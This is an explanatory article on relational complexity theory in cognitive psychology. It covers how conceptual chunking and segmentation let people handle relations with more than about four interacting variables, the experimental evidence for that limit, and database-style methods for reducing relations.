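# Conceptual chunking and segmentation: how people handle relations with too many variables

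## Relations, variables and working memory

Conceptual chunking and segmentation are two ways people cope with problems that involve more variables than they can consider at once. Both terms come from relational complexity theory, which the psychologist Graeme Halford and the computer scientists William Wilson and Steven Phillips set out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998). The theory concerns working memory, the limited system people use to store and work with information they currently need. Its central claim is that adults can relate only about four variables to one another in a single mental step.

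A person can know every part of a relation and still be unable to hold the whole relation in mind. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is very hard to follow, even though its words are familiar and so are the events it describes: the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. A reader has to find the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two, and, as Halford and colleagues point out, cannot be sure of any of them before understanding the whole sentence. In *New insights into human intelligence* (1998), a University of Queensland news release, Halford described the same difficulty in people who make decisions at work, in jobs such as ambulance dispatch, air traffic control and fire fighting. They typically have all the knowledge and skill the task needs, but have difficulty because of how much they must combine in one decision.

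Something similar happens in memory for lists. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on a random word from the list. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. Because this finding is about memory and Halford's theory is mainly about reasoning, it supports the theory only by analogy.

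### Relations and arity

A relation is a set of ordered combinations of things for which something holds. "Larger than" is the set of all pairs in which the first thing is larger than the second, so it contains (cat, mouse) but not (mouse, cat). The arity of a relation is the number of places it has. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, give examples with one to four places. "Fido is a dog" is an instance of a unary relation, which has one place. "Larger than" is binary. Addition is ternary because it links two numbers and their sum, as in (2, 3, 5). Proportion is quaternary, and (2, 3, 6, 9) belongs to it because 2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9. In general, if S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are the sets of things that can fill the n places, a relation of arity n is a subset of S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, the set of all possible combinations.

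A variable, which Halford also calls a dimension, is a place that different things can fill. Halford and colleagues use the choice of a restaurant to show how variables accumulate. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation is binary, a set of pairs that match each amount of money with one or more restaurants. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when the person has plenty of money than when they have little, the relation becomes ternary, a set of triples such as (plenty, anniversary, the expensive place). Adding hunger, which might make the person extravagant but only when they are not really poor, makes the relation quaternary. Each member of the relation then combines an amount of money, a level of importance, a state of hunger and a restaurant. Three influences on the choice give a relation of arity four because the restaurant itself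 takes up a place.

Grasping this relation takes much more than remembering one dinner, which is a single quadruple recording what somebody chose on one evening. A person who has the whole relation in mind can also work out how the choice would change on a smaller budget, or infer from the restaurant, the money and the hunger how important the occasion probably was. Halford and colleagues call this omnidirectional access, meaning that a person who knows all but one part of an instance can recover the missing part, or at least a few candidates for it.

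### Interaction

The restaurant example depends on the way the influences modify each other. In statistics, two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Crump, in *Factorial ANOVA*, a chapter of a university textbook, explains this with an imaginary experiment. People hunt for differences between two pictures, with or without loud and irritating noise, and with or without a reward of five dollars for each difference they spot. The invented averages are these:

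| | No distraction | Distraction | Effect of distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Reward | 11 | 9 | 11 − 9 = 2 |

The size of the interaction is the difference between the two differences, which statisticians call a contrast:

(10 − 5) − (11 − 9) = 5 − 2 = 3

If the reward had added one point everywhere, the second row would be 11 and 6, distraction would lower the score by five points with or without the reward, and the contrast would be zero. With a contrast of 3, nobody can state the effect of distraction without specifying whether there was a reward. The average of the two effects, 3.5, doesn't match the effect in either row.

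The order of an interaction is the number of variables that modify one another's effects, so this one is two-way. The corresponding relation also includes the outcome, so a two-way interaction corresponds to a ternary relation, a three-way interaction to a quaternary one, and so on.

Interaction also forces a person to consider several things together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips make this the core of their method in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* (1998), their reply to commentators on the original article. In one of their examples, which uses no numbers, "John is smarter than Stan" means that John could be first or second among three people, and "Tom is smarter than John" means that John could be second or third. Only the two statements together establish that John is second, with Tom above him and Stan below.

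### Storing and processing

Psychologists had often measured the limits of working memory by the number of items a person could keep in it. Halford and colleagues object that keeping an item is different from using it, and give mental addition as an example. To add 79 and 86, a person might first add 9 and 6, get 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1. Then 7, 8 and the carried 1 make 16, and the answer is 165. While working on the tens, the person is only storing the 5. Adding the 9 and the 6 was processing, because the two numbers together determined a result. Relational complexity measures only the processing load.

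There is evidence for separating storage from processing, since holding information briefly does not necessarily interfere with thinking about something else. For this reason the psychologist Alan Baddeley divided working memory into a store for images, a store for short sequences such as a list of digits, and a central executive that does the processing. The separation is not perfect. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* (2016) points out that knowledge a person must keep ready for later in a task can add to the mental demand even when it is irrelevant to what they are doing now. Halford and colleagues can accept this, because they count the availability of memory, along with expertise and skill, among the other factors that affect a task's difficulty. But it means that an experimenter who wants to measure relational complexity has to hold the storage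 load constant.

### The hardest step

Relational complexity is the number of interacting variables that a person must represent together in the hardest single step of a task. A long task can therefore have low relational complexity, as counting the peas in a box does, because every step is easy. Andrews and colleagues describe a task's demand as its peak load rather than the total amount of processing. They apply the idea to the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured disks between three poles to reach a target arrangement. A move that does not depend on any other relates only a disk and a pole, so it is binary, and a long series of such moves is still binary. If the white disk has to move but the yellow disk lies on top of it, the solver must consider the white disk, its destination and a temporary place for the yellow disk together, so the step is ternary.

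Load depends on how many objects a person must relate in one step, not on the total amount of information. In their reply to commentaries on the 1998 article, Halford and colleagues show that a person can put eight objects in order using relations with only three places. Two commentators had taken the theory to imply that the task requires a relation with eight. Suppose a person knows that A is larger than C, and then learns that A is larger than B. The order could be ABC or ACB, and comparing B with C settles which. That step relates three objects. The person can fit in the remaining objects the same way, without relating more than three in any step.

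The full definition also requires that the count assume the least demanding strategy available to humans for the task. An analyst therefore cannot determine a problem's complexity from the problem statement alone, and needs an account of how people solve it. Two analysts who assume different strategies may well arrive at different numbers.

### One quaternary relation at a time

Halford and colleagues propose that adults can process about one quaternary relation at a time. They call the limit soft because the studies they draw on give a range of values around four. Later, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues found that people did worse on four-way than on three-way interactions and performed at chance on a five-way one.

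One quaternary relation puts a heavier load on working memory than two separate binary relations, although both involve four variables in total. If each variable has ten possible values, two binary relations allow 2 × 10² = 200 combinations in total, while a quaternary relation allows 10⁴ = 10,000. The quaternary relation also links six pairs of variables rather than two.

People use many concepts that involve more than four variables. Conceptual chunking recodes several variables as fewer, usually one. For example, distance and time can be recoded as speed. The person then cannot use the relations among the original variables until they restore those variables. Segmentation divides a task into steps that each fit within capacity, which the person carries out one after another. To do this, they must know the steps or be able to plan them.

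Someone who can do neither may fall back on a simpler representation that leaves something out. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three variables and then analysing it with a series of two-way tests. The analyst would find the effect of each variable and every two-way interaction, but would miss the three-way interaction. Suppose the picture experiment had also compared rested and tired people, in equal numbers. The contrast is still 3 among rested people, but it is −3 among tired people because the reward makes distraction worse for them. The three-way interaction is the difference between these contrasts, 3 − (−3) = 6. An analyst who ignores tiredness will average the contrasts, get zero, and conclude that reward does not affect distraction, although it does in both groups.

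These numbers are deliberately extreme. Halford and colleagues expect that a person who falls back in this way will probably be correct in most respects, since most of what matters in a task usually survives the loss of its highest interaction. At work, being mostly correct may not be enough. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford said that an overloaded worker may become unable to go on, or may revert to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A worker who cannot go on at least knows that something is wrong. Halford considered the second outcome more serious, and thought the problem most acute under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances.

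### What the limit does not cover

The limit applies to reasoning, language comprehension and other processes in which a person represents relations explicitly. Halford and colleagues exempt vision and other modules, which are systems that specialise in one kind of input, such as signals from the retina or the inner ear. Modules can process much more at once, but people cannot reprogram them by thinking. So a person's ability to take in a complicated scene at a glance is not evidence against a limit of four variables.

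Learned associations are exempt too, though the boundary is less obvious here. Researchers have trained animals to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and so on, and then offered them B and D, a pair that was not in the training. Even pigeons tend to choose B. Halford and colleagues note in their reply that models containing only a learned strength of preference for each item explain the pigeons' choices well, even though the behavior looks like an inference from two relations to a third. These models don't represent a relation between B and C, so there is no relational complexity to measure. Halford and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artificial neural networks. If a typical three-layer network can perform a task, they take that as a good indication that the task is basically associative.

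The theory can be tested despite these exemptions, because Halford and colleagues list properties that relational knowledge must have. Without that list, a defender could attribute any success with six variables to association. The properties include omnidirectional access and the ability to change what one does without relearning it. For instance, someone who understands that exactly one of two objects is correct can switch to the other as soon as the first turns out to be wrong. If people could do such things with six interacting variables in a single step, on new material for which they had no chunks, the proposed limit would be wrong.

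## The evidence for a limit of about four variables

Halford and colleagues first arrived at the figure of four by comparing older studies. In 1975 Broadbent noticed that people recall things they know in groups of about three. In 1984 Fisher estimated that people who scan a display usually process four items at once, with a range from three to five. Halford and others later estimated that four or five items are active in memory at once. These studies measured how many items a person can hold or scan, whereas the theory concerns how many variables a person can relate. Halford and colleagues equate a variable with a chunk, because each is an independent unit that can carry any amount of information. Because this is an assumption, the limit on relations needs its own evidence.

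They also asked 30 academics and graduate students with experience of statistics to name the most complex interaction they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction links three influences to an outcome, so the most common answer fits a limit of four variables. But these were only people's estimates of their own ability.

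### Reading interactions from graphs

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain gave 30 academics sets of bar graphs that showed an interaction, each with an incomplete verbal description, and asked them to complete the description to match the graphs. People made more errors and took significantly longer on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than guessing on a five-way interaction. According to the University of Queensland, the participants also became less confident. One of them said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

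A more complex interaction also needs a bigger graph and a longer description. If every variable has two values, each additional variable doubles the number of bars, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, reused the task with 86 college students and controlled for this by comparing one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, and one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones. This kept the number of bars and the amount of text about the same. The problems were about cake preferences: fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, rich or low in fat. Students solved two problems of each kind, choosing among four answers while the graphs and text stayed on the screen.

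| Problem | Bars | Students with both problems right | Share of answers right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 of 86 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 of 86 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 of 86 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 of 86 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Adding one interacting variable while keeping the number of bars the same lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points in the smaller graphs and by 12 in the larger ones. Doubling the bars and text without adding an interacting variable, as in the two middle rows, left accuracy at 84%, although students took longer. Students always did the smaller problems first, so practice may have offset some of the added difficulty of the larger graphs. Even so, the number of interacting variables seems to have mattered more than the amount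 of material.

Du and Sun reproduced the decline but not the collapse, because they did not use five-way interactions. Their students also did far better on four-way interactions than the 25% expected from guessing, so if there is a limit here, people do not fail abruptly when they reach it.

### Counting the variables in a graph

It is less clear how many variables the students were relating. The descriptions began with a preference, such as for fresh cakes over frozen ones, and then stated how it changed with the flavour of the cake and the other variables. Du and Sun explain that the wording presents the difference between fresh and frozen as a single entity. A reader can then think of the preference for fresh cakes as one thing that grows or shrinks. This preference is a conceptual chunk that combines the freshness of a cake with how much people like it.

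The chunk may explain why Halford's publications count the variables differently. The 1998 article counts the outcome as a variable, so a four-way interaction relates five variables: freshness, flavour, icing, richness and liking. In 2005, Halford and the other experimenters concluded from the graph task that the limit is four variables, and Halford called a four-way interaction a "four-dimensional task". They appear to have left the outcome out. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* also gives about four as the most that adults could recognise in these graphs. By the 1998 count, Du and Sun's students often succeeded with five variables, one more than the proposed limit. If they packed freshness and liking together, they had only four variables to relate, and the two counts agree.

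This preserves the limit of four but weakens the experiment as evidence for it. Halford and colleagues recommend measuring capacity with unfamiliar material because people have not learned any chunks for it, but here the wording provided one. The results fit either a limit of four variables counted after chunking or a limit of five counted before it.

The other way to reduce the load is segmentation, and interactions do not rule it out. In the picture-hunting experiment described earlier, it took three subtractions to find the two-way interaction: two to find the effects of distraction and one to compare them. The same method works for a five-way interaction with 32 bars. Subtracting the bars in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives eight, and so on down to a single number:

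16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31

Each of the 31 subtractions relates only three numbers, and most adults could do them all with a pencil and some instruction. Someone working in their head would have to keep their place and remember up to four earlier results while subtracting the next pair of bars, even in the order that requires remembering the fewest. The task therefore makes segmentation impractical but not impossible. In 2005, Halford and his colleagues claimed only that the task constrains people's ability to break the problem down.

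Du and Sun's results suggest that students did not solve the problems by subtraction. A four-way interaction is the difference between two three-way interactions, so it takes 15 subtractions, while a pair of separate three-way interactions takes 14. The memory load is similar too, though a student with a pair of interactions might use the first result to eliminate some answers and then forget it. Subtraction should therefore have made the two problems about equally hard, but accuracy was 84% on the pair and 72% on the four-way interaction. Students more likely tried to understand how the variables affected one another and found this harder with four influences than with three.

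The display may also have contributed to the failure on five-way interactions. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* describes many cases in which people behaved very differently with two graphs of the same information. Matching the number of bars does not remove this problem, because 32 bars may be a poor way to show a five-way interaction. Presenting the same interaction in several formats would help separate the effect of the display from the effect of the number of variables.

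### Evidence from other tasks

Most other experiments compare relations with two, three or four variables. They can show that each additional variable makes a task more demanding, but they provide less evidence about where people reach their limit.

Maybery, Bain and Halford measured how demanding a simple inference is in a 1986 experiment that Halford and colleagues summarise. Adults read two statements, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "John is smarter than Stan", one after the other, then judged whether a third statement was consistent with the first two. At some point a tone sounded, and they had to say "beep". A slower response indicated that the main task was taking up more of their capacity. In a control task, the two statements had nobody in common, as in "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan".

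The theory implies that people will be slowest while they read the second of two linked statements, because they then combine two binary relations into a ternary one. The experimenters found this pattern and showed that interference between the two responses could not explain it. Combining the statements was also more demanding than understanding negatives such as "John is not as tall as Tom", which earlier researchers had considered a major source of difficulty. The number of people mentioned does not explain the result either, since the linked statements mention three and the unlinked ones four.

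Studies of sentences come closer to the proposed limit. In 1994 Andrews and Halford asked people to rate sentences with up to five roles for nouns to fill, such as who watched and who was watched. The most difficult had one clause nested inside another, as in "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed." Difficulty increased with the number of roles, and faster in nested sentences. People called sentences incomprehensible only if they had four or five roles, and 88% of those judgments were about sentences with five. Of the judgments about five-role sentences, 96% were about nested ones. Sentences with five roles rarely caused such trouble when readers could deal with them one clause at a time, so comprehension depended on both the number of roles and whether readers had to work them out together.

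These were ratings, but later experiments also tested comprehension. They measured how well readers could combine relations and how much they could hold in memory. Skill in combining relations predicted comprehension of the harder sentences even after the experimenters controlled for comprehension of easier ones, whereas memory span did not. This supports the theory's distinction between processing and storage.

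Performance on ordering tasks was much better. Du and Sun gave 220 students statements such as B < G, G > K and B < K, and asked them to put the letters in order. The students solved an average of 9.66 out of ten problems with three letters and 9.52 out of ten with four. The difference was statistically reliable but very small. Since the students had unlimited time, they may have built the order one letter at a time without ever relating four letters in one step.

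Birney, Halford and Andrews introduced the Latin Square Task in 2006 to vary relational complexity while keeping the rules the same. Each shape may appear only once in every row and column of a grid, and the solver has to work out which shape belongs in an empty cell. Some problems need only a single row, but harder ones require information from a row and a column, or from several of each. Solvers can use segmentation here too, because they can often fill in another cell first and use the result.

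Accuracy on this task also depends on what people did just before it. Du and Sun found that students did better after completing analogies between distant subjects, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food, than after completing analogies between similar ones. In the graph task, students who had produced distant analogies solved four-way problems in about 60 seconds, compared with 70 for students who had only evaluated such analogies, but they were not reliably more accurate.

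Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, examined whether the ability to combine relations accounts for differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They showed 146 psychology students a series of grids, each with nine three-digit numbers. The students had between four and five seconds to decide whether the last digits in any row or column followed a rule. The digits had to be all the same, in ascending order or all different. Li and Birney class these rules as unary, binary and ternary. "All different" is the most complex because the student has to compare every pair. For 2, 9 and 5, that means comparing 2 with 9, 9 with 5, and 2 with 5. Li and Birney varied the demands on attention separately, by repeating distracting digits within a grid or carrying numbers over from the previous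 one.

Students made more errors as the rules became more complex. Li and Birney estimated how much each student's accuracy fell, and found no reliable relationship between this drop and fluid intelligence. The drop in accuracy due to the attention demands was not related to fluid intelligence either, although overall performance was. A conventional analysis did seem to connect complexity with intelligence. In the part of the experiment with distracting digits, scores on the "same" rule explained 6.7% of the variation in fluid intelligence. Adding scores on the "ascending" rule raised this to 12.8%, and adding the "different" rule raised it to 16.4%. But scores on a hard rule also reflect everything the easy rules require, such as reading the digits quickly, which is why Li and Birney estimated the drop in accuracy. They concluded that neither relational integration nor attentional control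 predicts fluid intelligence alone, and that the two are most useful together.

If people differ in a general capacity to relate variables, and this capacity is central to intelligence, then added complexity should impair the performance of less intelligent people more. Li and Birney found no sign of this, though they could have missed a weak relationship because their intelligence tests were short and two of the three had low reliability. Their result does not cast doubt on the effect of complexity itself.

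### Whether the limit can be tested

Chunking and segmentation make the theory difficult to refute. If someone solves a problem with eight variables, a defender of the limit can say that the person must have grouped some variables together or worked in steps. Juan Pascual-Leone, who commented on the 1998 article, wrote that without explicit rules the two processes become "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". John Sweller was more sympathetic because he had found in experiments that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of how demanding a task is. But he also found that what people chunk depends on their expertise, so the same problem can have a different complexity for a novice and an expert.

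In their reply, Halford and colleagues agree with Sweller about expertise and argue that an analyst must establish how people perform a task before counting its variables. They illustrate this with one of Sweller's problems: if Friday comes five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? If Sunday is day 1, the problem has the same structure as x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Most people find the equation easy because they have learned to solve it in steps, each relating at most three numbers. They have no such routine for the days of the week, so they have to understand how all the parts fit together before they can plan one. Both problems have the same answer, Wednesday (day 4), but their complexity differs because people use different processes to solve them.

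This answers Pascual-Leone only if the evidence about the process is independent of the result. It would be circular to infer from people's success that they chunked, and then use the chunking to explain their success. Halford and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers must verify their model of the process separately. They also recommend material for which people have no ready-made chunks, such as size relations among strangers. People can easily understand that John is taller than Tom, but if they have never heard of either man, they can't have already memorised the order.

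Their other safeguard is that people cannot process sources of information separately if those sources interact. Andrews and Halford tested this with young children, who had to order coloured blocks from clues such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children could build the tower using one clue at a time, but they needed both clues together to predict whether red or blue would be higher. Children under five almost always succeeded when they could consider one relation at a time, but rarely when they had to combine two. Once the experimenters accounted for the number of relations in each decision, success did not differ significantly between building and predicting. These results agreed with the theory's advance predictions of when segmentation would help.

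Chunking was harder to identify in experiments that Usha Goswami published in 1995, and their interpretation was disputed. Halford and colleagues hold that children first process ternary relations at a median age of about five. Goswami showed children two sets of three cups, pointed to the smallest, middle or largest cup in one set, and asked for the corresponding cup in the other. Four-year-olds were right 86% of the time and three-year-olds 70%. Halford and colleagues replied that children might just choose the cup closest in size to the one she pointed to. They calculated that this strategy gives the right answer in 24 of the 36 possible cases. In another eight, children would have to guess between two equally close cups, so the expected score is 28 out of 36, or 78%.

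That explanation does not work for another of Goswami's experiments, in which children matched glasses of lemonade that were a quarter full, half full and full to boxes of chocolates. Halford and colleagues suggested that children might chunk "half" and "full" together as "larger". They would then always be right about a quarter and would have to guess between the other two, giving an expected score of

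1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

or 67%. Three-year-olds scored 54%, but four-year-olds scored 87%. Halford and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested whether the older group's score was reliably above 67%, and that these children were on average only a month short of five.

The chunking explanation came after the results, as Pascual-Leone feared. But Halford and colleagues had to specify which items the children packed together, and this gave an expected score that the four-year-olds exceeded by 20 points, so a proposed chunk can be shown to be wrong. The theory becomes difficult to test only when its defenders invoke chunking or segmentation without saying which variables people packed or which steps they took. The safeguards worked well for the tone and block experiments, where a control task separated the relations, but less well for the graphs, because the wording supplied a chunk and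 people may have been able to avoid the limit by subtracting.

### Rival accounts of the limit

Even if people have trouble with more than about four variables, Halford and colleagues may be wrong about why. They base their explanation on artificial neural networks that represent relations. In one kind of network, each thing in a relation has a pattern of activity across n units, and the network needs a separate unit for every combination of units from the different patterns. The name of the relation also has a pattern, so a relation with four places requires n⁵ units. With n = 16, this is 1,048,576 units, compared with 65,536 for a relation with three places. The model explains why each additional variable requires so many more units, but it predicts a limit of four only if the brain has the right number of units available.

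Another kind of network keeps things separate by the timing of their activity. Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimated that about five distinct signals fit into one cycle, enough for the name of a relation and four places. They thought up to ten might be possible, with some interference between them. Both kinds of network therefore suggest a soft limit, with more errors as the number of variables increases.

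Pascual-Leone counted variables differently and arrived at a higher limit. Halford and colleagues count four variables in the proportion a/b = c/d, while Pascual-Leone also counted the two ratios and got six. Halford and colleagues point out that this approach implies a capacity of seven from the age of 15, and say that Pascual-Leone offered no evidence for it. They count the ratios only if people compute them, so the number of variables again depends on the process.

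Nelson Cowan attributes the limit to the focus of attention, which can hold only a few chunks at once. This is primarily a limit on storage and applies whether or not the chunks are related. Halford and colleagues treat remembering an ordered list as a binary task, however long the list is, because it only requires matching each item with its position. A longer list is harder to remember but has the same relational complexity. The tone experiment favours their account over a simple count of items, because the task with fewer people in it was more demanding.

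The number of items people can remember also depends on what the items are. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) asked 181 people to recall up to four sets of items, usually of different types. Participants recalled more in total than people usually do from a single set. A limit of about four items in one kind of memory test is therefore weak evidence for a limit of four variables in reasoning.

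Oberauer attributes the difficulty to bindings, the temporary links between items and their positions or roles. Jones (2026) also supports a binding account, finding that the same storage mechanisms operate across very different types of information and track the limits of people's performance. The binding account is close to Halford's, because representing a relation requires binding a particular thing to each of its places. To understand a nested sentence, for instance, readers have to bind each noun to the right verb.

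The two accounts differ over what happens when the number of variables stays the same but the things that fill them become easier to confuse. If difficulty comes from bindings interfering with one another, people should make more errors, but relational complexity would not change. The paired graphs offer nearly the opposite comparison. Two three-way interactions and one four-way interaction both required students to match 16 bars with the right conditions, but students did better on the pair. The number of bindings alone does not explain this. A binding account could explain it if it also limited how many bindings people can use together in one step, but it would then be very close to relational complexity theory.

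## How many variables a relation really has

The number of places in a relation, its arity, can overstate how many variables a person has to relate. A list of people with the city and country they live in has three columns, but the country depends only on the city. Two shorter lists, one of people and their cities and one of cities and their countries, contain the same information. Halford and colleagues therefore distinguish arity from effective relational complexity, the smallest number of variables a relation can be reduced to without losing information. To find it, they split the relation into smaller ones, recombine them and compare the result with the original.

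### Splitting and rejoining

Both operations come from the theory of relational databases, which store relations as tables. Each column is a place in the relation, and each row is an instance of it. A projection is the table left after deleting some columns and any duplicate rows. A join combines tables by matching rows that agree in the columns they share. Joining the projections of a table always brings back every original row, so any lost information shows up as rows that the original table did not contain.

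Halford and colleagues begin with three facts:

| Person | Game | Location |
|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school |
| John | soccer | park |
| Mark | soccer | park |

Splitting this table at the game gives two binary relations:

| Person and game | Game and location |
|---|---|
| John, tennis | tennis, school |
| John, soccer | soccer, park |
| Mark, soccer | |

Tennis is paired only with the school and soccer only with the park, so joining the two relations gives the same three rows as before. The original relation therefore has an arity of three but an effective complexity of two.

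Now suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. The list of people and games stays the same, but the list of games and locations gains the pair (soccer, school). Soccer now matches two players with two locations, and the join contains (John, soccer, school), which never happened. Splitting the table at the person or at the location produces false triples too:

| Triple | True? | Split at game | Split at person | Split at location | All three projections |
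|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, tennis, school | yes | present | present | present | present |
| John, soccer, park | yes | present | present | present | present |
| Mark, soccer, park | yes | present | present | present | present |
| Mark, soccer, school | yes | present | present | present | present |
| John, soccer, school | no | present | present | present | present |
| John, tennis, park | no | absent | present | absent | absent |
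| Mark, tennis, school | no | absent | absent | present | absent |

Halford and colleagues stop after the three splits and conclude that the relation is ternary. Each split uses only two of the three binary projections, so the last column adds a stricter test in which a triple has to match all three. This test removes (John, tennis, park), because nobody played tennis at the park, and (Mark, tennis, school), because Mark never played tennis. But (John, soccer, school) passes, because John played soccer, John played at the school, and somebody played soccer there, though on three different occasions. Binary facts about people, games and locations cannot rule this triple out, so the conclusion is correct.

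*Logical reduction of relations* (Koshkin, 2024) restates a theorem by Ronald Fagin. A table can be split into two at a shared column without losing information exactly when, for each value in that column, every entry on one side occurs with every entry on the other. This table fails the condition because soccer has two players and two locations, but only three of the four combinations occurred. If John had also played soccer at the school, the table would have five rows and would reduce to two binary relations again, so the larger number of facts does not make the relation ternary.

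Halford and colleagues compare the change to an interaction. With three facts, the game alone predicts the location. With four, the player also matters, but only if the game is soccer.

### Is transitive inference ternary?

The theory treats transitive inference as ternary, and much of its evidence comes from experiments on it, such as the one in which people had to respond to a tone while combining two statements. Halford and colleagues use the reduction technique to support this classification. They treat an inference as a triple of statements: a first premise, a second premise and a conclusion. If R stands for a relation such as "taller than", and a, b, c and d are four people in order of height, there are four valid inferences:

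| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| aRb | bRc | aRc |
| aRb | bRd | aRd |
| aRc | cRd | aRd |
| bRc | cRd | bRd |

Deleting any one column leaves four different pairs, so there are three binary projections with four rows each. Joining any two of them gives six triples, of which two are false:

| Column shared by the two projections | False triples in the join | Pairs missing from the third projection |
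|---|---|---|
| Second premise | (aRc, cRd, bRd) and (bRc, cRd, aRd) | (aRc, bRd) and (bRc, aRd) |
| First premise | (aRb, bRc, aRd) and (aRb, bRd, aRc) | (bRc, aRd) and (bRd, aRc) |
| Conclusion | (aRb, cRd, aRd) and (aRc, bRd, aRd) | (aRb, cRd) and (aRc, bRd) |

All the statements in the false triples are true of these four people, but the conclusions do not follow from the premises. Halford and colleagues find false triples with every split and conclude that transitive inference does not reduce to binary relations. This is a mistake because each false triple contains a pair that is missing from the projection left out of the join, as the right-hand column shows. Joining all three projections therefore removes all the false triples and returns exactly the original four triples.

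This also holds with more than four people. In any transitive inference, the second premise begins with the person who ends the first. The conclusion begins with the same person as the first premise and ends with the same person as the second. Each of these three requirements concerns only two statements, and the three together define the inference.

Database theorists call the wider property a join dependency: a table equals the join of some set of its projections, however many that takes. Koshkin gives a simple example of a relation that needs the wider test, "x, y and z are all different". The conditions x ≠ y and y ≠ z allow (2, 9, 2), and only the third condition, x ≠ z, excludes it. Li and Birney classed this rule as ternary in their experiment with digits. A table is in fifth normal form if its only such splits are those that follow from its keys, the sets of columns that identify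 each row. The table of four games is in fifth normal form, but the table of four inferences is not.

Halford and colleagues themselves use the wider test in an appendix, where they rebuild "a is larger than b, which is larger than c" from its three binary projections. Two of these are enough, because a > b and b > c imply a > c. So there is no mathematical reason to call either the ordering of three people or the inference about them ternary.

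The classification may still be psychologically correct. Halford and colleagues also define effective complexity psychologically, counting only the ways of splitting and recombining that people can actually use. All three requirements of a transitive inference must hold at once, and how hard that is depends on the task. Someone checking a finished inference can compare the statements two at a time, and only has to remember that no comparison has failed so far. Someone looking for the conclusion needs both premises. With five people in the order a, b, c, d, e, the premise bRc leaves bRd and bRe as possible conclusions, while cRd leaves aRd and bRd. Only bRd fits both. A person could list the possibilities from one premise and cross some out using the other, but would have to know this method and keep the list in memory. Halford and colleagues acknowledge that people may lack the strategy for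 a split that is possible in theory, and that the extra pairs (here, four triples become twelve pairs) may also be a burden.

Their description of how a join produces an inference suggests where the load comes from. Given that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tom, joining the pairs (John, Mary) and (Mary, Tom) at Mary produces (John, Mary, Tom). Deleting the middle column leaves the conclusion, (John, Tom). The premises and the conclusion are binary, but the procedure passes through a triple. In *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, Phillips, Wilson and Halford likewise describe the inference as integrating two binary relations into an ordered triple. This is a better argument than irreducibility, and it fits the finding that people respond most slowly while they combine the premises. But it means the reduction technique cannot measure mental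 load by itself, because a relation can split into binary parts that people find hard to put back together.

### A relation whose projections contain no information

Halford and colleagues' clearest example of an irreducible relation is "x is greater than y times z", where x, y and z are positive rational numbers. For any y and z, some x is greater than their product, such as yz + 1. For any x and y, a small enough z satisfies the relation, such as x/(2y), which makes the product x/2. Likewise, for any x and z, a small enough y satisfies it. Each of the three projections onto two variables therefore contains every possible pair. Joining them gives every possible triple, including (1, 2, 3), although 1 is not greater than 2 times 3.

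Koshkin proves in general that if a relation excludes some combinations but its projections exclude none, no join of smaller relations can reproduce it. Irreducible relations are far more common than reducible ones. If each place in a ternary relation can take the same ten values, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible relations, and Koshkin's bound implies that at most one in 2⁷⁰⁰ of them reduces to binary projections. But the relations people deal with are not a random sample, and many are structured like the one between cities and countries.

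Even "x is greater than y times z" becomes binary once somebody computes the product p = yz. The relation is then x > p, and y and z are no longer needed. The reduction technique doesn't produce this simplification because it only deletes columns, and p would have to be added as a new one. An irreducible relation is therefore irreducible only in terms of the variables the analyst started with.

Computing p relates three numbers, so the new variable does not lower the peak load in this example, but it can in a larger relation. Whether a balance scale tips depends on four variables, the weight on each side and its distance from the centre. Any three of these values are compatible with a balanced beam, given the right fourth value, so the projections again exclude nothing. But a person can multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the two products. Each multiplication relates three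 variables, and the comparison relates two. Halford and colleagues accept this analysis but point out that planning these steps requires understanding how all four variables determine the result.

### Giving every event a name

Halford and colleagues use the games example to consider the objection that analysts can make any relation binary by adding new variables. Let JTS name the event in which John played tennis at the school. A binary relation between events and participants then contains (JTS, John), (JTS, tennis) and (JTS, school), and three similar pairs for every other event. The same method works for relations with any number of places, so every relation would have an effective complexity of at most two and the measure would be useless.

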